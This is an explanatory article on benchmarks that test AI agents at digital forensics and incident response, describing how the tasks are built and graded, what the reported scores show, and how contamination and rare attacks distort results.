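# Benchmarks of AI agents in digital forensics: how they are built, graded and read

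## What a forensic investigation asks of an AI agent

Digital forensics is the recovery and interpretation of traces on computers and networks to establish what happened there. Police forces use it in criminal cases. Companies and public bodies use it as part of incident response, which also includes containing a security breach and repairing the damage. Since about 2025, researchers have been building benchmarks that give this work to AI agents. A language model receives the evidence left by a staged attack, examines it with software tools and submits its conclusions. The researchers then compare those conclusions with what they know took place.

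### The evidence and the people who read it

*Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), written for the US standards agency NIST, divides an investigation into four phases. This outline is still sound. Investigators first collect data without altering it, logging everyone who handles it. They then examine the data for the few pieces that matter, analyse those pieces to answer the question that started the investigation, and report their findings. Benchmarks usually test an AI agent on only the last three phases, because the researchers have already collected the data. The agent then never has to decide, for instance, whether to cut the power to an infected machine, which can save temporary files on the disk but loses everything in memory.

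Investigators call a piece of digital evidence an artefact, and the main kinds differ a good deal in what they can show. A disk copy holds whatever survives a shutdown: documents, programs, settings, scheduled jobs and system logs. Deleted files often remain too, because deleting a file usually just marks its directory entry as deleted and leaves the contents in place. An intruder who wants to return after a restart will normally have left something on the disk, such as a scheduled job that starts a hidden program.

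A memory dump is a copy of a machine's working memory at one moment. It can show which programs were running, which network connections were open and what commands a user had just typed. Some of this information may never be written to disk. The memory's contents are lost when the machine loses power, and copying them changes them slightly. Kent and colleagues therefore advise collecting the most short-lived data first, starting with the list of network connections.

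A network capture records the traffic itself, so an investigator can see which addresses exchanged data, when, how much, and, if it was unencrypted, what it contained. Firewall logs record the same activity in less detail, usually without the content. Neither reveals much about what happened inside the machines at either end. For example, a capture can show that a computer downloaded a program without showing whether anyone ran it.

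That gap is one reason for keeping logs on the machines as well. Security teams use the word telemetry for all the records that computers, networks and security products produce as they run. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) uses a very detailed kind, which lists the files that each program reads, writes or executes and the connections it makes. One scenario in its benchmark, AuditBench, lasts three minutes and fills 1,782,760 lines, in which the model has to find a single event. The lines are also hard to interpret, because each records only a small action, such as a process opening a file, and the analyst has to work out from many of them that somebody was stealing data.

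Most findings come from combining sources. In an example from Kent and colleagues, a network intrusion alarm points to a machine, the machine's audit log links the event to a user account, and a third log on the same machine shows what that account did.

In a large organisation this work falls to the security operations centre, or SOC, the team that watches the organisation's systems and investigates alerts. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, places the SOC at the centre of detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Analysts spend much of the day on false alarms. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one working SOC in which only 0.01% of network alerts belonged to true attacks. An analyst has to decide which alerts deserve more time and, when an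 attack is real, work out how far the intruder got. Anand and colleagues count both tasks as investigation, separate from detection, which generates the alerts. Specialist incident handlers may take over a confirmed case, and many organisations send the hardest jobs, such as a physically damaged disk, to outside firms.

Mistakes at this stage affect the later ones. In the NIST model of an incident, detection leads to response and then to recovery, and a team that has overlooked one of the intruder's ways back in will restore a machine that the intruder can still enter. Drawing a confident conclusion from thin evidence can do as much harm. Kent and colleagues count finding that no conclusion can yet be drawn as a proper result of an analysis, and they want the report to consider every plausible explanation when more than one remains.

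### What an agent is

In this field, an agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it calls a tool, reads the output and decides on the next step. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) describes the loop as three operations. The model uses what is in its memory to produce a response containing an action, typically a command. The environment executes the command and returns an observation. The software then updates the memory with the response and the observation. One pass through the loop is called a turn.

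The model runs this loop inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and limits. The harness's design can greatly affect how well the agent performs. The original Cybench agent, for example, kept in memory only the first prompt and the last three rounds of responses and observations. It would lose an early clue after a few rounds unless the model had carried it forward in its notes. This severely handicaps an investigation that depends on connecting an address seen at the start with a program seen at the end, however well the model understands attacks.

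APTInvestBench limits its search tool to 32 kilobytes per response, with further pages on request, and lets the model write up to 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) over the whole case. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside.

Grading requires a ground truth, the hidden record of what really happened. Researchers stage attacks instead of using real ones mainly because nobody knows everything that happened in a real breach. Anand and colleagues generated part of their data themselves, writing down each step and its time as they carried it out. Staged attacks are less realistic, since a laboratory machine on which somebody performs one scripted attack has less other activity than an office network. For the rest of their scenarios, Anand and colleagues used a large public dataset of system logs, whose creators had published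 a timeline of the attacks in it.

### One investigation from lead to report

Wang and colleagues publish an example run from APTInvestBench. Its case reconstructs an intrusion by APT27 that was described in an incident report. APT stands for advanced persistent threat, a skilled intruder who maintains access for a long time, and APT27 is the security industry's label for one such group. Software generated the log records, and invented values replace the victim's details that the report had redacted. The case contains about 166,000 records covering 44 hours, and roughly one in 2,000 belongs to the attack.

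The investigator was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model in the Codex harness. It began with three unverified alerts, one from the attack and two from ordinary activity, and was not told which was which. Its instructions required it to run a prepared query for each alert, and then it chose its own searches.

One alert concerned a web request. The agent used the address of the computer that made it to find a later request, which sent data to a page called error2.aspx. Pages of this type run code on a Microsoft web server when someone requests them, so one that the site's owners did not put there is a serious matter. The next step was to find out where error2.aspx had come from.

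The web traffic could not show this, so the agent turned to the server's own records, where it had to combine two. One recorded the file's creation and identified the creator by a process identifier, in effect a serial number for a running program. The other linked that identifier to w3wp.exe, the web server's worker program. Together, they established that the web server had written the page.

From there the agent followed process identifiers, which link each program to the one that started it. These led to two more programs, s.exe and thinprobe.exe, and on a separate branch to a third, plugin_host.exe. The server's records also showed thinprobe.exe opening an external connection. The agent found a matching encrypted session in the logs of Zeek, a network monitoring tool, which gave it two independent records of the connection, though only the server's identified the program.

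The logs also contained a certificate-status query close to this session. Computers routinely make such queries to check that a website's security certificate is still valid, and the agent set it aside as background. Small decisions like this are typical of an investigation. An investigator who includes everything that happened near the attack will produce a longer and more alarming report that contains innocent events. The benchmark's instructions include a warning against this: suspicious activity belongs to the incident only if cited evidence connects it.

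The final report left three points as hypotheses: which weakness the attacker had exploited, whether the web request had caused the file to appear, and what had passed over the encrypted connection. The investigation took 22 tool operations: fourteen searches, seven look-ups of full records and one summary of the available sources. These returned 152 different records. The report cited 39 of them, enough under the benchmark's rules to support ten of the thirteen actions in the attack. Wang and colleagues picked this run partly because it had found and cited a good deal of evidence, so it is an example of competent work and can't be used to judge average performance.

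### From exam questions to open cases

The first tests of language models in security looked very little like this. According to *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a review by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, the benchmarks of 2023 were mostly multiple-choice exams on clean text. Models soon scored so close together near the maximum that the exams were no longer useful for comparing them.

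CyberSOCEval, published by Meta in 2025 as part of a larger suite, is a later and much harder example of the type. Its questions cover logs of malware running in a test environment and about 45 threat reports, and a question can have several correct options. According to SentinelLABS, the share of malware questions on which models picked exactly the right set ranged from the teens to the high twenties in per cent, compared with 0.63% for guessing. On the threat reports, the range was about 43% to 53%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. These scores describe the models of that time and are now out of date. Still relevant is SentinelLABS's objection that the format supplies the right question and the relevant evidence, when working those out is the hardest part of the job in a SOC.

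Capture-the-flag exercises introduced tasks in which the agent has to act. In these competitions, a team solves a security puzzle to find a secret string, the flag, which proves it succeeded. Zhang and colleagues took 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions and placed the agent in a container, a self-contained software environment, where it could run commands. The tasks fell into six categories, including forensics. They measured difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, which ranged from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

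Because a flag is scored all or nothing, Cybench also breaks each task into subtasks with their own questions, such as which file contains the account credentials. An agent that answers four of five gets a subtask score of 4/5, even if it never finds the flag. Without the guidance of these subtasks, none of the eight models tested in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved a task that had taken the fastest humans more than eleven minutes, a limit specific to the models of that year.

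Flags are easy to grade because a simple program can check them. But a contestant looking for a flag already knows that there is something to find, which no investigator knows in advance. Fifteen of the 51 scenarios in AuditBench contain no attack, and Anand and colleagues found that the five models they tested often mistook harmless activity for an attack. A test made up only of flags would have missed that failure. Most capture-the-flag tasks also put the agent on the attacker's side, before any damage. The newer benchmarks start after the break-in and leave the agent to decide where to look.

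Digital forensics benchmarks for AI agents take four forms. Each requires the agent to produce a different kind of output, so each needs its own grading method, and percentage scores from different forms can't be compared.

In the most guided form of the task, the agent answers questions about evidence it can search, and the grader compares each answer with a key. Even then, the score depends on how correct answers are counted. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports both the number of scenarios in which a model answered every question correctly and the average share of correct answers per scenario. A model that got nine questions in ten right in every scenario would score zero on the first measure and 90% on the second.

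Other benchmarks have the agent search logs for signs of an attack instead of answering questions. One is the *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, which *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) lists in its references as an evaluation of threat hunting, the SOC's name for such searches. The grader needs both recall, the share of malicious events that the agent found, and precision, the share of its reported events that were malicious. Recall alone is not enough, because an agent could reach perfect recall by reporting every line in the log.

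A report on a compromised machine is written in prose, so it cannot be graded by matching it word for word against an answer key. In *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a disk snapshot and the alerts from a security product, and must describe the intrusion, assess the machine's weaknesses and plan its repair. Security experts divided the expected content into checkpoints, which are graded separately. Three language models, called LLM judges, each decide independently which checkpoints the report has met, which is meant to dilute the bias of any one judge. The reliability of the score depends on the judges as well as the agent.

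The fourth form, used in the APT27 case, requires the agent to cite the individual records behind each claim so that the grader can check whether those records are enough to establish it. The grader gives no credit for a correct guess without that evidence.

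## Asking questions about evidence the agent is given

The benchmarks that give the agent the most guidance resemble the exercises that junior analysts train on. The agent receives the artefacts, a short description of the incident and a list of short-answer questions, such as which address sent a malicious file or what name the intruder gave a program. It has to find the answers itself, but, as in the multiple-choice exams, someone else has already worked out which questions are worth asking.

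### Twenty-five incidents from training websites

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* introduces SIABENCH, a broad benchmark of this kind. SIABENCH has 229 questions about 25 incidents taken from CyberDefenders, Blue Team Labs Online and TryHackMe, three websites where people learn to defend networks. Eight incidents (87 questions) involve network captures, seven (60) memory dumps or disk copies, six (46) malicious files, and four (36) phishing material or server logs.

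The agent works on a Linux machine with command-line forensic tools and can install more. It gets one question at a time and works on each until it answers, gives up or runs out of turns. The model that runs the agent also summarises the output of each command, so that long logs do not fill its memory. Another language model then compares the agent's answer with the answer key.

Eleven models were tested. The "complete" column in the table gives the number of incidents, out of 25, in which a model answered every question correctly. The other columns give the average percentage of correct answers per incident, first overall, then by type of evidence and by difficulty.

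| Model | Complete | Overall | Memory | Malware | Network | Other | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 82 | 79 | 74 | 88 | 84 | 88 | 81 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 81 | 76 | 76 | 88 | 80 | 89 | 80 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 71 | 70 | 69 | 69 | 81 | 80 | 68 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 58 | 57 | 59 | 51 | 73 | 71 | 51 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1 | 49 | 44 | 53 | 48 | 55 | 62 | 40 | 30 |
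| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 42 | 29 | 40 | 42 | 66 | 57 | 31 | 14 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 41 | 24 | 35 | 53 | 57 | 53 | 31 | 26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 33 | 24 | 36 | 27 | 53 | 45 | 23 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 23 | 15 | 22 | 23 | 42 | 37 | 13 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 17 | 9 | 14 | 14 | 38 | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 23 | 14 | 1 | 0 |

The newest models here date from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher, and the pattern of the scores is more useful than their level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 have almost equal averages, yet one completed eight incidents and the other five. A single mistake is enough to make a model fail the whole incident, so the average is steadier for comparing models. The number of completed incidents matters more to someone who hopes to hand over a case without checking the result.

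The scores in the "hard" column come from only three incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all ten questions about the hard network case but only five of the 15 about the hard memory case, where the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered eight. A different choice of cases could easily have changed the scores in this column.

A mistake on one question can also cause mistakes on later ones. An agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from a network capture can't answer later questions about that PDF. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* lists this dependence as the leading cause of failure for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because of this dependence, the 229 questions amount to fewer than 229 independent tests.

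In a separate part of SIABENCH, the agent judges whether each of 135 alerts is a true or false alarm, given the alert and the traffic around it. Only four models were tested on this part. GPT-5 judged 132 alerts correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 127, DeepSeek-Reasoner 119 and GPT-4o mini 93.

These scores may not be high enough to act on in a working SOC, where as few as one in 10,000 alerts can be real attacks. In this test, 55 of the 135 were. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mistook seven of the 80 false alarms for attacks. At that rate, a SOC with one real attack per 10,000 alerts would have about 875 false alarms wrongly confirmed as attacks for every real one. GPT-5 mistook none of the 80, but with so small a sample its true error rate could still be almost 4%.

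### Questions that give away the answer

Questions written for trainees often contain part of the answer. One that SIABENCH adapted was "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" A port scan is a series of connection attempts that shows an intruder which services a machine offers. The original wording reveals that a scan took place and that a single address was behind it. SIABENCH splits it into two questions: whether the traffic contains any evidence of port scanning and, if so, which address was responsible.

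They also removed technical details that pointed to the answer, such as the mention of a PowerShell script in a question about stolen passwords. They took out numbers, so a question about the attacker's "two IP addresses" became one about whether any addresses looked suspicious. And they dropped questions that depended on outside knowledge, such as the name of a ransomware family.

The rewriting could help a model or hurt it. When GPT-4o mini was given the original port-scan question, it looked for the busiest connection and named the scan's target instead of the computer running the scan. The new wording led it to count connection attempts to each port, and it found the right address. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the new wording of a question about a memory dump. The original asked about a PHP file (a kind of web page) that the attacker had visited, so the model searched for ".php" and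 found the address at once. Without that hint, it searched for programs and archives, found nothing useful and stopped. These are single examples, and they don't show how much the rewriting changed the overall scores.

The new questions still guide the agent a good deal. Asking whether there was a port scan, for example, directs the agent to look for one. The answer is also presumably always yes, since the researchers started from questions that had answers and all 25 incidents are real attacks. A model that accepts every suggestion would therefore lose no points. Fourteen security professionals and researchers rated on a four-point scale whether the changes brought nine of the rewritten questions closer to real investigations. Those with at least a year in a SOC gave an average of 3.22, slightly below the 3.35 from those with less experience.

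GPT-5's average fell by 11 to 15 points, depending on the type of evidence, when the researchers presented all of an incident's questions together, even though seeing the full list should give more away. They attribute the drop to the model losing focus. Asking one question at a time therefore spares the agent some of the planning.

*CyberClear* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations of attack reconstruction for relying on predefined clues that an analyst with only the logs would not have. The SIABENCH researchers largely accept this limit. They test what a junior analyst does under direction and exclude open-ended investigation. A good score is therefore evidence that a model can assist someone who knows what to ask.

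### What counts as a correct answer

The simplest grader compares the answer with the key character by character. This takes almost no compute and requires no judgment, but it marks a correct finding as wrong if its format differs from the key's.

*DFIR-Metric* (Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues, 2025) has three parts, the first of which contains 700 multiple-choice questions on forensic knowledge, drawn from certification exams and official documents. Each of 14 models was tested on every question three times, with the correct option in varying positions. GPT-4.1 was right 93% of the time, and right all three times on 89% of the questions. Mistral's small 3B model scored 56% and 26% on the same measures, so many of its correct answers were probably luck.

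The second part has 150 capture-the-flag-style tasks, built from 50 templates that are each filled with three different sets of random values. One task, for example, hides a flag in a scrambled dump of bytes. The model gets a single prompt and can't run any code. GPT-4.1 solved 47 of the 150 tasks, and solved all three versions of 28% of the templates. The scoring deducts points for wrong answers but not for skipped questions. Some models worked out the right answer but got no credit because they returned it in the wrong format.

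Format matters even more in the third part. Its 500 tasks are searches for text in disk images, though Cherif and colleagues describe them as disk and memory cases. The tasks are based on files that NIST uses to test forensic software. The model writes one Python script that must find every matching file, deleted or not, and print the results in a fixed layout. A missing comma or misplaced bracket invalidates the whole answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the nine models tested on this part, with five correct scripts, and six models produced none.

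Cherif and colleagues conclude that current models can't yet carry out complete forensic workflows, but their results can't support that conclusion for agents. The models they tested had one attempt and never saw the output. Syntax errors stopped 217 of GPT-4.1's scripts and 309 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from running, but an agent would have seen the error message and tried again. The test also left out the reasoning models available at the time.

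*CFA-Bench* (De Santis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more tolerant grader, a simple pattern search that checks the agent's output for the right answers to four questions. The benchmark contains recorded network traffic from 20 staged attacks on 13 services, such as databases and web servers. Using a packet-reading tool and web search, the agent must work out which service the attacker targeted, whether that service was vulnerable, which flaw the attacker used and whether the attack succeeded. It must identify the flaw by its exact CVE number, which is its entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The recordings contain only the attack, so the agent never has to find it among ordinary traffic.

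De Santis and colleagues tried three agent designs, all with GPT-4o. The most accurate named the service in 42% of cases and the CVE number in 14%. The three designs scored between 13% and 24% on whether the attack had succeeded, which is strangely low for a yes-or-no question. Fifteen of the 20 attacks had succeeded, so an agent that always answered yes would have scored 75%.

Part of the explanation is that a run counted as wrong if it stopped early because the model's memory was full. *CyberSleuth* (Fumero, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, reports another cause, found while testing a similar agent. The agent tended to declare an attack unsuccessful whenever it lacked evidence, which is usually the wrong guess in a set where most attacks work. The score therefore partly reflected how the agent guessed when it did not know the answer. *LLM agents security duality*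 (2026), a survey, nevertheless lists only one success rate for CFA-Bench, 23.5%, which is the best result on this question.

Fumero and colleagues expanded the set to 30 incidents and added the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure that accounts for the imbalance. It is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for random guessing and −1 for answers that are always wrong. Their first agent design scored below 0. Redesigning the agent with better web search, long-term memory and sub-agents for separate jobs raised its accuracy on the CVE number from 14% to 68%.

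The CFA-Bench and CyberSleuth answer keys differ in one place. CFA-Bench lists the attack on version 2.4.50 of the Apache web server as successful, and CyberSleuth lists it as failed, for what appears to be the same capture of 114 packets. Researchers can get the ground truth wrong even when the attacks are staged. With 20 incidents, changing one answer in the key moves a score by five points.

SIABENCH uses a more flexible grader: a language model that judges whether the answer means the same thing as the answer key. It can accept a correct address inside a sentence, but it makes some errors of its own.

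### Credit for getting part of the way

Cybench's subtasks were one way to soften all-or-nothing scoring. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such scoring can hide. Its benchmark, DeepRed, gives the agent the attacker's role in ten capture-the-flag challenges, so it doesn't directly measure forensic ability, but the scoring problem is the same. In preliminary tests no agent captured the final flag in any of the ten challenges, so scoring by flags alone would have given every model zero.

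They therefore divided each challenge into checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining a first foothold on the machine. One language model summarised the log of each run, and another marked which checkpoints the agent had reached. On this measure, the scores of the ten models in the main experiment ranged from 5% for Nemotron-3 Nano to 35% for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. MiniMax-M1 came second at 22%. Each score is an average over three runs per challenge.

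The logs also showed that the agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of 60 permitted steps. Some gained access as an ordinary user and then looked for the flag without trying to become administrator, while others kept repeating a command that had failed. Someone trying to improve an agent can use these details, which scores of zero alone would not have revealed.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues took their checkpoints from published solutions, which may skip steps or describe only one of several routes. An agent that took another route could miss checkpoints for steps it didn't need, though they found no such case when they checked runs by hand. Every checkpoint also counts equally, although finding a service is much easier than taking over the machine, so an agent that scores 35% may have completed mostly the easier steps.

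Partial credit can reverse a ranking. For their disk searches, Cherif and colleagues defined a Task Understanding Score based on whether the model's script used the right starting position for the file system, path to the disk image, search text and file type. The score for each task is the fraction of these four choices that were right, and the overall score is the average over all tasks. GPT-4.1 ranked first with 38.5% despite solving one task, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24.8% after solving five.

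As defined, none of the four criteria requires the script to find anything, so a model could score 100% without recovering a single file. The score measures how well a model has understood the instructions, which helps distinguish between models that all fail the task, but it can't show which models would complete it.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by making partial credit worth less than a correct answer. The evidence is 57 log tables from a fictional company that Microsoft uses to demonstrate its security products. The researchers staged eight attacks there, including a ransomware campaign and a takeover of business email accounts. The agent queries the tables and has to work out for itself what the columns contain.

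Wu and colleagues generated the questions automatically from the company's security alerts. They built a graph that joins each alert to the accounts, machines and addresses it mentions, so two alerts about the same account are two steps apart. For each question, the software picks two alerts. It gives the agent details from one as a starting point and uses an account, machine or address attached to the other as the answer. A language model then writes the question, and the shortest path between the two alerts serves as a reference solution. The method produced 7,542 questions, and they used 589 for testing. Because the test questions come from only eight attacks, many cover the same events.

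A correct answer earns 1. A wrong answer earns partial credit for each intermediate finding from the model solution that it contains. The last finding before the answer is worth 0.4, and each earlier one is worth 0.4 times the one after it. If the solution identifies an account and then a machine before reaching the answer, an agent that reports both but misses the answer gets 0.4 for the machine and 0.16 for the account, or 0.56 in total. Partial credit stays below two-thirds however many findings the solution has.

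The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 0.582 and GPT-4o at 0.293. Claude's average may include partial credit, in which case it answered fewer than 61% of the questions correctly. Its scores ranged from 0.491 to 0.825 depending on the attack.

Scores depend heavily on the alerts. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o, Wu and colleagues removed the alert tables, and the average score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. When they kept only the alert tables and removed all the raw logs, the average rose to 0.459. They point out that this is expected, because the questions were built from alerts. The benchmark therefore partly measures how well an agent reads the conclusions of other security software. The score without alert tables would be a better guide to how an agent handles an attack that set off no alerts.

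### Answers the model may have seen before

SIABENCH uses incidents with published solutions, known as write-ups, because these supply an answer key that anyone can check. The write-ups may also be in a model's training data, which is called contamination, so the model might remember an answer instead of finding it.

One way to keep a model from recognising a case from its training data is to disguise the task. For SIABENCH, the researchers used a language model to paraphrase every description, removed the names of companies and users, and gave the files neutral names, so that "lala.pcap" became "capture.pcap". This removes cues from the prompt but leaves the evidence unchanged. Many of the addresses and file names in the evidence are answers to the questions and therefore appear in write-ups of the case, so a model trained on a write-up could still recognise the case once it opens the files.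 The researchers also asked the models about each incident by name, which may expose a model that can recite the solution but not one that only recognises details in the evidence.

Tasks published after a model's training data ends are a stronger test for contamination. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* reports results on seven such network challenges, with 68 questions, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Claude answered 41 correctly (60%) and GPT-4o 25 (37%), compared with averages of 69% and 51% on SIABENCH's own network incidents. The researchers take Claude's continued lead as a sign that contamination had little effect. But if both models had seen write-ups of the older incidents, both would have scored lower on the new ones, and Claude could easily have stayed ahead.

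The new challenges may simply have been harder, which would also explain the drop. On another four challenges, most of them easy, GPT-4o scored 75% and GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly. The new challenges also kept their original wording, while SIABENCH's questions had been rewritten. The test makes it unlikely that memory explains most of the scores, but it can't rule out an advantage of several points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tops the table, was not tested this way because too few suitable challenges had appeared since its training data ended in July 2025.

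Random values protect against memorised answers more directly. In the capture-the-flag part of DFIR-Metric, the log lines, keys and attacker actions can change with every version of a task, so a model can't rely on a memorised flag. It may still have memorised the method, but that is closer to the knowledge a human analyst brings to a case. The approach suits small puzzles best, because it would be much harder to change every address and account in a memory dump without leaving contradictions.

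An agent with web search might also find a write-up of the challenge during the test. Al-Kaswan and colleagues filtered flags and known solutions out of the search results, and saw none get through in the runs they checked by hand. But they could not rule out that the models had been trained on the challenges, particularly where the developer keeps the training data secret.

Researchers who stage their own attacks start with unpublished evidence, but models may be trained on it once it is released. Wu and colleagues call leakage unlikely because their benchmark is new, an argument that weakens with each model trained after the benchmark's release. Most of the CFA-Bench incidents also use well-known flaws, which a model may recognise from a few lines of traffic even when the recordings are new. This is not cheating, since a human expert would do the same, but it doesn't show how the agent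 would handle an unfamiliar flaw.

Fumero and colleagues tested whether the agent depended on memory by using the ten incidents they added, which all involve vulnerabilities published in 2025. The agent could look these up on the web but was unlikely to know them from training. It solved 80% of the incidents, which suggests that it did not depend on memory. However, the new incidents were smaller, with at most 135 packets per capture, while the largest older capture has almost 10,000. A model trained in 2026 has probably read about these vulnerabilities, so testing it the same way would require newer incidents.

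## Searching logs for an attack without guiding questions

A threat hunter looks for intrusions that may not have set off any alarm. The hunter has the logs and perhaps a suspicion, but no list of questions to answer. The hunter also doesn't know how many malicious events the logs contain, and so can't tell whether the events found so far are all of them or only 1%.

Much innocent activity also looks like an attack. An administrator who lists every account on a server is doing what an intruder often does soon after breaking in. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, an article on a security conference's website, adds that a clue may become useful only when the hunter links it to one that appears 40,000 events later.

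### Hunting in Windows logs

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests this skill with 106 recorded attack procedures from a public collection of Windows logs. The procedures cover 86 entries in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour. For each test, a simulator combines several procedures into one campaign, shifts their timestamps and disguises details such as machine names and network addresses.

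The agent gets a general threat briefing and a database of 75,000 to 135,000 records. It can make up to 50 queries and must submit the exact times of the malicious events. The answer key comes from Sigma rules, which describe suspicious patterns in logs in a format that many security products can use. A rule might match every record of a word processor starting a command prompt.

To pass, a model needs a recall of at least 50% on every tactic (ATT&CK's term for an attacker's aim, such as gaining access or collecting data). Chona and colleagues regard this as the minimum a SOC should require before letting a model hunt unsupervised.

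None of the five models tested in the paper passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding 3.8% of the malicious events on average and reaching 50% on five of 13 tactics. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash didn't reach 50% on any tactic. No run found every malicious event.

The benchmark comes from Simbian, a security vendor whose chief executive is one of the three authors. In late April 2026 the company announced results for 11 models from more than 880 runs. According to Black Hat MEA, Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the events, GPT-5 2.24% and Gemini 3 Flash 1.44%. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* lists the newer Opus 4.7 among the 11, so that model evidently did no better than Opus 4.6. Simbian does not seem to have published results for later models, and scores from early 2026 are a poor guide to what current models can do.

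Simbian also gives each model a coverage score, the average share of attack evidence it found per tactic. Opus 4.6 scored 46% and GPT-5 17%. Opus 4.6 found less than 5% of the events, yet Jacobs (2026) reports in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* that its lowest score on any tactic was 25%. An overall share would not normally be lower than the share for every tactic, so the coverage score probably counts something broader than single events, perhaps attack steps for which the agent flagged at least one record.

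That difference matters because one action by an intruder can leave dozens of records. An agent that flags only one of them has found the action but hardly any of the events. One record is often enough for an analyst to start an investigation, so the figure of about 4% probably makes the models look worse than they were. Even on the more lenient measure, though, the best model missed more than half of the evidence.

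Some models treated the hunt as complete and stopped before using all their queries. A player in a capture-the-flag exercise can stop on finding the flag, but a hunter has no such signal. Simbian ran the models in a simple loop of reasoning and querying, and a harness that made them check for missed activity might have helped. Simbian sells such a harness, so it benefits when models fail without one. It also presents the scores as evidence that models attack better than they defend, which a test of defence alone can't establish.

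The pass mark has a weakness because, as defined, it depends only on recall and doesn't limit how many innocent events an agent may report along with the malicious ones.

### Precision when attacks are rare

That limit matters a great deal in a log where attacks are rare. Suppose 70 records in 100,000 belong to an attack, slightly more than in the APT27 case. An agent with 90% recall flags 63 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 99,930 records, it raises about 999 false alarms. Its precision is then about 6%, because only 63 of the 1,062 flagged records belong to the attack.

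The general formula is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *r* is the recall, *b* is the base rate (the share of all records that are malicious) and *f* is the false-alarm rate (the share of innocent records that the agent flags). When *b* is very small, precision depends mostly on *f*. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 5.9% to 6.5%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 39%, with recall still at 90%.

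Accuracy, the share of all records that the agent judges correctly, is almost useless here, because an agent that flagged nothing would be 99.93% accurate. Simbian's claim that it has reached 95% accuracy in customers' networks, using techniques such as a better harness, has the same problem. In the SOC where only 0.01% of alerts belonged to true attacks, dismissing every alert would have been 99.99% accurate. Without the corresponding recall and precision, the company's figure can't be compared with its benchmark scores.

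Security teams often find it more useful to know how many false alarms they will get in a day. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports the recall a system reaches before exceeding ten false alarms a day. It also separately counts alerts set off by innocent activity that the researchers had labelled as resembling an attack.

Ten a day is a strict limit. One of the datasets in that study contains 1.05 billion login events recorded over 58 days at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, or about 18 million a day. To stay within that limit, a system that judged each event separately could wrongly flag at most one in 1.8 million. At the 1% rate in the example, it would raise about 180,000 false alarms a day.

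### Reading every line of a log

AuditBench, the June 2026 benchmark from Anand and colleagues, provides measured rates from 51 scenarios covering four tasks. In one task, the model judges whether an alert is real. In the other three, it finds where an intruder created a way back in, moved to another machine or copied data out. The instructions name the task, so the model knows what kind of activity to look for.

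Software divides each log into chunks of 400 or 1,000 lines and gives every chunk to the model. The model doesn't have to search the logs or decide where to look, so this is not a test of agents. A model that misses an attack was given the relevant lines and failed to recognise them.

Of the 51 scenarios, 25 come from the researchers' own virtual machines and 26 from OpTC, a public dataset from the US defence research agency DARPA. The table shows the OpTC results. The first number in each cell counts the attack instances the model found, and the second counts its false alarms.

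| Model | Real alerts (5) | Ways back in (4) | Moves between machines (19) | Data theft (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 / 12 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 3 | 2 / 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 / 12 | 3 / 7 | 3 / 12 | 2 / 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 / 24 | 2 / 18 | 1 / 15 | 2 / 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 / 115 | 3 / 22 | 7 / 30 | 2 / 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 / 116 | 4 / 34 | 6 / 33 | 2 / 22 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found all four ways back in and raised 34 false alarms in 64,234 lines. The false alarms were 0.05% of the lines but about nine in ten of its findings. The lines cover eight minutes of activity in total, so at the same rate a single machine would produce more than 250 false alarms an hour. The real rate might be lower, since the researchers chose some of the recordings because they contained an attack or had misled another detector. GPT-5 raised only three false alarms but missed one of the four ways back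 in.

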